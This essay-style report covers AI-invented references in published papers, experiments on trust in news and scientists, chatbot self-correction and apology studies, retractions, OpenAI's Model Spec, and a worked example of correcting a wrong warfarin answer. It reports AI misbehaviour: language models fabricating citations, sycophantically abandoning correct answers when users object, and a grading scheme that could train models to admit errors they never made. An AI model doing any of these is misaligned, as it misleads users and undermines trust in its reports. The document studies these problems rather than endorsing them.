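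An audit of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Bove, publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

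The audit could not establish what caused the fabrications. Practical Neurology lists paper mills, which sell fake papers, and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, since there was no obvious change in people's honesty in 2024.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, addressed the question of cause more directly. They checked 111 million references from four collections of papers and counted those whose titles matched nothing in several large databases. Some references had failed to match before chatbots existed, because of typing errors and obscure sources, so the researchers attributed only the increase above that earlier rate to AI. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 AI-invented references in 2025. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more of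 these references.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the invented references were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. Peer review did little to remove them. Among 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

The two audits disagree about how common invented references are. Both covered PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. Topaz's team found about one invented reference in every 24,000 it could check, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate there at 0.27% in August 2025, or about one in 370. The first figure is lower partly because it averages over three years, including 2023, when invented references were rare. Topaz's team also counted individual references that it judged to be fabricated and left out those without a PubMed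 identifier, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. The true rate is uncertain, but both audits show a steep rise.

Audits can also be wrong. An earlier version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were phantoms. The corrected version puts the share of fabricated references at about 0.14% and attributes the first figure to how the audit extracted and classified references. Someone who read only the first version would overestimate the problem by a factor of about 120.

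An invented reference shows carelessness, not that a paper's results are wrong. A reader who learns of one should trust that paper noticeably less, especially the claim the reference was supposed to support. Even at a rate of one affected paper in 277, the audits give little reason to distrust the other 276. It is more concerning that reviewers and publishers failed to catch or retract the affected papers, because readers rely on reviewers and publishers to find errors of every kind, and most errors are harder to spot than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

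No poll seems to have measured how the public reacted to these audits. Experiments suggest that stories about a failing system lower trust in scientists slightly, and these audits are easy to report as that kind of story. The effect may be larger if people already dislike the idea of scientists using AI.

It may also become hard to tell whether an error came from a paper or from an assistant's account of it. An assistant that repeats a false reference from a published paper has quoted its source accurately, and a user who discovers the problem will have good reason to blame both the assistant and the paper.

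### When AI makes human sources more valuable

AI errors might have the opposite of the effect De Tender fears. If assistants and AI-made content turn out to be less reliable than people thought, human experts may look better by comparison. The economist Filipe Campante, quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable."

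The argument holds even if people trust the reliable source less than before. Suppose a good newspaper gets 5% of its stories wrong and 20% of social media posts are wrong, and AI fakes then raise these rates to 7% and 35%. Readers should trust both somewhat less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 percentage points to 28, so they have more reason to read it.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, in February and March 2025. They randomly gave each reader one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated, and the other asked in which countries the pictures had been taken. On average, people got 28% of the questions right on the AI quiz, compared with 88.4% on the other.

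People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation (by 0.31 standard deviations) and trusted every news source slightly less. The table shows average trust out of a maximum of 3.

| Source | Average trust | Fall caused by the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.90 | 0.02 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | 0.02 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Instagram | 0.74 | 0.05 |
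| TikTok | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| X | 0.24 | 0.03 |

On average, trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is tiny. An earlier version of the paper by Campante and colleagues reported a drop of 0.1. De Tender is right that doubt spread to sources that had done nothing wrong, but people were far from distrusting everything.

The quiz also made people use the newspaper more. Their daily visits to its website rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group's. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled. The increase in visits came from people who already read the paper heavily, and light readers showed no change.

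The participants' behaviour fits the contrast effect better than their survey answers do. A pollster who asked only about trust would have concluded that the quiz had harmed the newspaper. Trust and reliance moved in different directions here, as they did for people who consult chatbots more than they trust them.

Two things limit what the experiment shows about science. First, about 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and they gave it nearly the highest possible rating. Someone who distrusts all scientists has no such source to turn to, and might react to AI errors by giving up on finding the truth. Second, the quiz used fake pictures, which make it harder to know what to believe anywhere online, whereas a chatbot's mistake about a vaccine is mainly evidence about the chatbot.

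The worry about misinformation does not seem to have lasted either. In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that those who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned about misinformation than the others. The higher number of subscriptions after five months may therefore come more from reading habits formed soon after the quiz than from any lasting change of opinion.

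### The missing experiment

Apparently no published experiment has shown people an AI assistant's error about science and then measured how much they trust scientists. *Below the Surface* (September 2026), a paper on the resilience of science, describes it as contested whether generative AI raises or lowers trust overall.

National polls can rule out only a very large effect of AI errors on trust in science. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn't extend to science or universities* (2026) reports that in a poll of 4,173 people in late July, the British public still held scientists in high esteem, even as trust in many other institutions collapsed. But in the 2025 Ipsos survey, according to the same outlet, 70% of people agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person, down from 82% six years earlier. The pandemic happened during those six years and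 could explain the fall without AI errors. Neither poll could detect an effect of a percentage point or less.

A good experiment would randomly assign people to see an assistant answer a science question correctly, make an error that it attributes to a named scientist, or make the same error without naming anyone. Another group would see the error in the scientist's own paper. Everyone would then rate the assistant, other assistants, the named scientist and scientists in general, ideally right away and again some weeks later. Half of those who saw an assistant's error should be told that the assistant caused it, because people who know only that the claim was false may blame the scientist.

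To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of 0.05 standard deviations, the average fall in trust among the German newspaper's readers, the experiment would need about 12,500 people in those two groups alone. A smaller study could still measure whom people blame, an earlier step where the effect is probably bigger. If almost nobody blamed the scientist, there would be little reason to expect a loss of trust in science.

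## How assistants should present corrections

An assistant that has given a wrong answer can correct it, defend it or never mention it again, and users may think differently of the assistant in each case. According to the fourth view, choices like these largely determine whether assistants help or harm appropriate trust. Assistants face such choices when they are wrong, when the user is wrong, when experts have changed their minds, and when they disagree with an expert.

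Researchers have tested chatbots that correct themselves and chatbots that correct users. Advice on how assistants should report a change in expert opinion has to rely mainly on studies of human sources, and advice on how they should disagree with an expert relies mostly on judgement.

### When the assistant is wrong

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's mistake. In the study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. Partway through, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. The table gives average results on seven-point scales.

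| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief in the false statement | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but people thought Drew was more honest and more expert when it had corrected itself (*d* of about 0.6 for both). Scientists who admit an error also tend to seem more honest, but they sometimes seem less expert.

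Sen and Lee's experiment shows that Drew was rated more credible when it corrected its own error than when someone else did. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Participants rated Drew only after the correction, and Drew made a mistake in every group, so its initial credibility is unknown. Self-correction may have preserved that credibility, restored part of it or even raised it.

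People may have rated the self-correcting Drew as more expert partly because it had shown them more knowledge. When it corrected itself, it asked participants for their reasoning and then challenged that reasoning with evidence. In the other two groups, it said nothing more on the subject after making the false statement.

Participants' comments suggest that honesty mattered too. Several who saw Drew correct itself took the correction as a sign of good faith, but one person in Dr. Kerry's group decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to hide a wish to lie.

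People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their belief more, but only when Drew made the correction (*r* = 0.38, compared with close to zero in the other groups). Sen and Lee recommend that designers of social chatbots build rapport partly for this reason. This advice seems risky for an assistant that answers health questions, because earlier research, as Sen and Lee note, found that a social bond makes users more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation, and the chatbot cannot identify in advance which of its statements it will have to take back.

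### Whether the credit is deserved

The researchers had planned both Drew's error and the correction, and Drew would have told the next participant the same thing about spinach. One participant mistakenly said that Drew "learns and updates his sources".

Ordinary assistants are in a similar position. A correction in one conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model, so another user can get the same wrong answer an hour later. A doctor who says "I misread your chart, and I'll check it twice from now on" gives the patient some reason to expect better, but an assistant that writes the same sentence may be unable to keep the promise.

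Still, users can have good reason to trust an assistant more when it catches its own mistakes. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong but corrects seven in ten of those errors before the user acts on them. Another gets 6% wrong and never corrects any. The first leaves its users with 3% wrong answers and the second with 6%, so users should trust the first assistant's final answers more, although they should trust its initial answers less.

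A single self-correction reveals little about that rate. It shows that the assistant made and caught at least one mistake. If the user had to point out the mistake, it doesn't even show that the assistant can find errors by itself.

Sen and Lee cite two findings about robots and AI advisers that fit this reasoning. In one, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after repeated failures. In the other, a demonstration that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level. Better performance gives people evidence of reliability that a promise does not.

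People do care how a chatbot apologises. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a reference or gave a woman stereotyped career advice. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, of which there were three kinds:

- A rote apology was just "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology added what had caused the error.
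- An empathic apology acknowledged the trouble it might have caused.

The same successful fix followed each of them.

Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall, and clearly preferred it for the booking time error. For the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because blaming biased training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented reference, the case closest to a question about science, participants had no significant preference among the apologies. The rote apology was the least popular for all three errors, although people who chose it often liked its brevity.

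The chatbot explained the invented reference by saying that it produced answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. It then offered another reference. If that explanation is true, the user in the story had good reason to check the new reference too, but the user thanked the chatbot and moved on. Among the participants who rejected an explanatory apology, about 7% said that the explanation made the chatbot less credible, which was a reasonable judgment for this error.

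Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, so the study doesn't show which one leads to appropriate trust. The apology that best matches users' trust to the assistant's reliability may make them slightly uncomfortable, because they learn from it that the problem could recur.

An assistant's account of its own error may also be wrong, since the reasons it gives for an answer need not match the process that produced it. Describing what was wrong is safer than speculating about why. The assistant should also make clear whose mistake it was. If it misreported a study, it should say that the error was in its summary, not in the study, because a user who hears only that the claim was false may blame the researchers. Nobody seems to have tested this suggestion, but it follows from the fact that people sometimes blame news sources for errors in AI summaries.

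### When the user is wrong

People can accept that a claim is false and still be influenced by it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Greitemeyer, described in *Countering False Beliefs* (Chan, Jones and Albarracín, 2017), participants read about a study that supported a hypothesis and then learned that the study had been retracted. They still believed the hypothesis more than a control group did. Apparently they had thought of their own explanations for why it might be true, and those explanations still seemed sensible after the retraction.

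Suppose a father believes that spinach is packed with iron and cooks it for his anaemic daughter. An assistant tells him that this is a myth. He accepts that, but he also remembers that leafy greens are good for the blood, that his grandmother swore by them and that his daughter seemed livelier last week, so a month later he is still relying on spinach.

Saying only "that's false" leaves all of these reasons in place. Chan and colleagues argue that a correction should explain in detail what was wrong, and should introduce the false claim as doubtful from the start rather than repeat it as if it were true and then contradict it. Repeating a claim can make it feel familiar, which can make it feel true.

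Sen and Lee used the truth sandwich, a format that follows similar advice. It states the fact, warns that a false claim is coming, explains why the claim is wrong and repeats the fact. For the father, the assistant could say that spinach is not an especially good source of iron because the body absorbs little of the iron it contains. It could then suggest better sources and tell him to ask the doctor whether his daughter needs a supplement. He needs these suggestions because his daughter is still anaemic, and he may well go back to spinach if he has nothing to replace it.

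The experiment with Drew offers some support for this format, since belief fell by almost three points out of seven, whoever delivered the correction. But no group got a plainer correction, so the format may not have caused the drop. Participants also rated their belief straight after the correction, and nobody asked them what they would cook. A lingering influence would be more likely to show up in their later decisions than in their answer to a direct question about spinach.

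Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask why someone believes the claim, so it could have found out about the grandmother. The dialogues about conspiracy theories suggest that answering a person's own reasons works well.

### When the assistant gives up a right answer

When a user objects to a correct answer, an assistant can hold its ground or give way. Giving way is common enough that developers have a name for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, sycophancy. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that a person asked for a better apology will usually push back a little or ask what was wrong with the first one, and they worry that sycophantic chatbots will not.

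People trying to make chatbots recover gracefully can overlook this problem. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for identifying an error, reassuring the user and continuing. In every conversation, the simulated user replied to the first answer with "I don't think that is right. Please try again", whether or not anything was wrong with it. Separate copies of the same model scored the replies, giving the version with instructions 76.7% of the available points and the version without them 48.9%.

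The test had no human participants and covered only eight conversations, and the copies that scored the two versions worked from different guidance. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the instructions work. The scoring scheme is more interesting because it gave points for identifying the error and reassuring the user even if there was no error. Training a model to do well on such a test could inadvertently teach it to admit mistakes it had not made.

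A user's objection is still some evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. If users object to half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, they will object to 50 wrong answers and 90 right ones. The table compares three ways the assistant could respond.

| Response to an objection | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers abandoned | Right answers at the end |
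|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always gives way | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Rechecks, then changes 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones | 40 | 9 | 931 |

The chance that an answer is right is 90% before the objection and 64% (90 out of 140) afterwards, which is low enough to justify checking again but still better than even. An assistant that always changes its answer after an objection will therefore be right less often than one that never does.

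The result would be different if the users were specialists who objected to 80% of the wrong answers and only 2% of the right ones. Then 80 out of 98 objections would be justified, and giving way every time would be quite a good policy. Assistants usually can't verify who is typing, but they can look at what the objection contains. An assistant has reason to recheck its sources when a user asks "Are you sure?" and reason to change its answer when the user cites a newer guideline.

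An assistant that gives way when a user objects looks honest, which can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. One of Drew's users said they would have more respect for anyone willing to correct their mistakes. If people feel the same about an assistant that abandons a correct answer, they will trust it more for a change that made it less accurate. If the abandoned answer was also the experts' answer, they will be wrong about the experts too.

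An assistant can reduce this risk by explaining why it kept or changed its answer, for example "I checked the guideline again and it still says this" or "you're right, the page I used is from 2019". If it apologizes and gives the opposite answer without giving a reason, the user should doubt both answers.

### When experts change their minds

Suppose a mother asks an assistant whether her baby can have peanut butter. Around 2000, American paediatricians advised parents of babies at high risk of allergy to wait until the child was three before giving them peanut. They dropped that advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. A 2015 trial then found that eating peanut early prevented most cases of peanut allergy in such babies, and official guidelines began to recommend it for many of them.

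An assistant could explain to her that the old advice rested largely on expert opinion, that the new advice rests on a trial, and that whole nuts are still a choking hazard for small children. She would learn less from hearing only that doctors used to say one thing and now say another, which is accurate but makes the change sound like fashion. How much evidence the old advice had is the most useful detail, because it helps her judge which other advice might change. Advice based on opinion can reverse when someone finally runs a trial, but reversals are rare once dozens of trials support the advice.

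This kind of explanation may not make people trust experts more, since explaining psychology's reforms did little to restore trust in psychologists. But if the mother becomes more confident in the new advice and less confident in the old, her trust has become more appropriate.

Assistants should also distinguish between a change of mind, an honest mistake and fraud. Chan and colleagues recommend that journals distinguish honest error from fraud when they retract a paper, and avoid casting doubt on a whole area of research. When they wrote, nearly 67% of retractions stemmed from misconduct, so readers told only that a paper was retracted could reasonably suspect cheating. An assistant that knows a retraction was due to honest error should say so.

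Scientists themselves seem to respond to the difference, at least in part. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers' earlier papers lost citations after a retraction, but not when the researchers had reported the error themselves. Another study found that a prominent retraction could reduce citations across a whole area of research, including citations to work by people who had done nothing wrong. If one bad paper can lower specialists' opinion of related work, it can probably do the same for members of the public who read a few lines about it from a chatbot.

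In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Other teams repeatedly failed to find the link, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2010. An assistant that says only "The journal withdrew the paper after 12 years" might leave the impression that scientists believed in the link for all that time. To be accurate, it has to separate what the journal did from what the evidence showed.

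### Retracted papers

Retracted papers are a particular problem for assistants because so much of the literature goes on treating them as sound. Chan and colleagues collect some striking examples:

- An early study found that more than 200 retracted articles had received 2,034 citations after their retraction, usually with no mention of it.
- Researchers cited a retracted article about a protein from body fat 776 times after its retraction, about three times as often as before.
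- Of 52 later citations of a retracted trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, two mentioned the retraction.

An assistant that draws on this literature, in training or through a search, can encounter the claim far more often than the retraction. Counting citations would then make the claim look well supported. As in Goldman's guru example, 776 citations of a withdrawn paper add nothing to the evidence for its claim.

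How often an assistant cites retracted or outdated papers probably depends on whether it looks up their current status or relies on what it learned in training. That status is often available. Publishers mark retracted papers with a watermark, CrossMark shows whether a document is up to date, and Retraction Watch reports retractions and the reasons for them. An assistant with web access could check these sources before citing a paper.

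An assistant that learns that a paper was retracted should say so even if the user didn't ask, and should say whether other studies support the paper's conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, and a user who hears only about the retraction may wrongly decide that the opposite is true.

The lack of a retraction is only weak evidence that a paper is reliable. Publishers had not retracted the great majority of the biomedical papers in which auditors found invented references. An assistant can fairly say that it found no retraction notice, but this doesn't establish that the paper is reliable.

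Assistants could help more people learn about retractions. According to Chan and colleagues, most people probably hear about them only through the popular media, if at all. Someone who asks an assistant about a supplement could learn in the same answer that the main trial behind it has been retracted.

### When the assistant disagrees with an expert

There is little direct evidence on how an assistant should word a disagreement with a named doctor or scientist. The experiments on AI second opinions show that disagreement can lower trust in a doctor before anyone knows who is right, so assistants should express it carefully. They should still express it, because they are sometimes right, and an assistant that always deferred to the expert would be useless as a check.

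An assistant should say what the evidence is and how strong it is. "Two large trials found no benefit" and "some people online report no benefit" both cast doubt on a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug, but a patient should react to them very differently.

An assistant that disagrees with an expert should also say what the expert may know that it does not. A doctor has usually examined the patient, seen the test results and read the notes, and may remember how the patient reacted to a similar drug. The assistant has only a few sentences typed by the user, and the study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues found that users often leave out details that matter. This gap in information may explain most disagreements between the two. The doctor can have a good reason to depart from general advice even when that advice is correct.

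For this reason, it is often better for an assistant to suggest a question than to state a conclusion. The patient whose pain turned out to fit shingles could have asked the first doctor, "Could this be shingles even without a rash?" That would have raised the possibility if the doctor had overlooked it, or led the doctor to explain why it had already been ruled out. A question is also easier to bring to an appointment than a chatbot's conclusion, which many patients hide for fear of seeming distrustful.

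This doesn't work when there is no time to ask. If a patient describes signs of a stroke and says that a pharmacist told him to lie down, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance, because an unnecessary ambulance does much less harm than an untreated stroke. But the assistant should not override the doctors in a case like that of the man with leukaemia who refused the treatment they recommended. When its doubts would lead someone to give up a treatment that could save their life, it should point them to another specialist and tell them not to stop treatment on its word.

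Assistants need to take similar care when they disagree with an official body. They can report the agency's position, what the main studies found and whether comparable agencies in other countries agree. They should also specify who said what, since Americans trust career scientists at federal health agencies much more than the agencies' leaders. If an agency's leaders change a recommendation against the findings of its own scientists' review, the assistant should tell the user about that disagreement rather than just write "the agency says."

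### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers' rules for their models already partly answer some of these questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to answer factual questions using evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several serious views, a model should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality", if there is no valid opposing view.

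This rule fits appropriate trust well in most cases, because expert acceptance usually matches the evidence. It gives less guidance when the two conflict, as they might if an official body lags behind the research. A model then has to decide how much weight to give each, so two models that follow the rule could give different answers.

OpenAI also says that a model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but should not "try to persuade the user". In many of the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, researchers instructed the model to persuade people. Following OpenAI's rule may not make corrections much less effective, however, since a model instructed only to inform people reduced their belief about as much as one instructed to persuade them.

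Each rule also has a level of authority that determines how easily a user can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, while a model can adjust "guideline" defaults, such as tone, based on hints in the conversation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, lists "Don't be sycophantic" at the firmer level and "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines.

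If OpenAI has kept that arrangement, a user who sounds impatient with hedging could get fewer warnings without asking for this or knowing that any were missing. Unlike the warmth of a reply, doubt about a fact is part of the information, so there is a good case for protecting it as firmly as truthfulness.

AI companies, however, face commercial pressure to use fewer caveats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, reduced unnecessary caveats that interrupted the conversation. This could be an improvement if the remaining caveats appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

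The rules are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes concern how models correct users and admit uncertainty.

A written rule is also only a goal. OpenAI says that the document does not claim its models already behave this way perfectly, and that training can teach them behaviour that conflicts with it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's tests of how well its models comply. It reports broad improvement over time, with a small part of the gain due to judging older models by newer rules. Compliance does not show how the rules affect users, who could ignore the warnings of a model that followed every rule on uncertainty.

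### A wrong answer about a medicine

Suppose a man takes warfarin, a blood thinner, every evening. On Tuesday afternoon he realises that he forgot Monday's dose and asks an assistant whether to take two doses tonight. It says yes, which is dangerous. A few minutes later he asks which foods to avoid, and the assistant looks up the patient leaflet and finds that its earlier answer was wrong. It could write:

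> Please don't take two doses tonight. I was wrong to tell you to, and the patient leaflet says not to. Skip the dose you missed and take your normal dose at the usual time. A double dose can raise your risk of bleeding, and warfarin works over several days, so you don't need to make up a missed dose all at once. Tell your clinic you missed a dose. If you have already taken two, call the clinic or a pharmacist now. I could make this kind of mistake again, so check any question about your dose with them.

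The parts of this message rest on different kinds of evidence.

| What the message does | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The assistant makes the correction itself | An experiment with a chatbot, which compared it with correction by others |
| It explains why doubling is wrong | Studies of human sources, and some support from experiments with AI |
| It says what to do instead | Mostly research on how people hold on to corrected claims |
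| It admits the error without a long apology | Judgement, since people's preferences among chatbot apologies were mixed |
| It says that the leaflet was right | Judgement, based on how people share out blame for AI errors |
| It puts the urgent instruction first | Judgement |
| It warns that the error could recur | Judgement |

The warning at the end may make the man trust the assistant a little less than a warmer message would. That is reasonable, because he has just seen it get a dangerous question wrong and the assistant hasn't changed since.

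Suppose he objects that his brother takes warfarin too and always doubles up after a missed dose. The assistant should keep its answer. The brother has not noticed any harm so far, as one would expect of many people who take an occasional risk.

Suppose instead he says that his clinic called this morning and told him to take a larger dose tonight because his latest blood test showed that his blood was clotting too easily. The clinic has seen the test, which the assistant hasn't, and clinics do adjust warfarin doses in response to such results. The assistant should explain that the leaflet's advice is about missed doses and that the clinic may have good reason to depart from it. It should also ask whether the clinic knew about the missed dose on Monday, which could affect how the clinic reads the test. If he isn't sure, he should call back before the evening.
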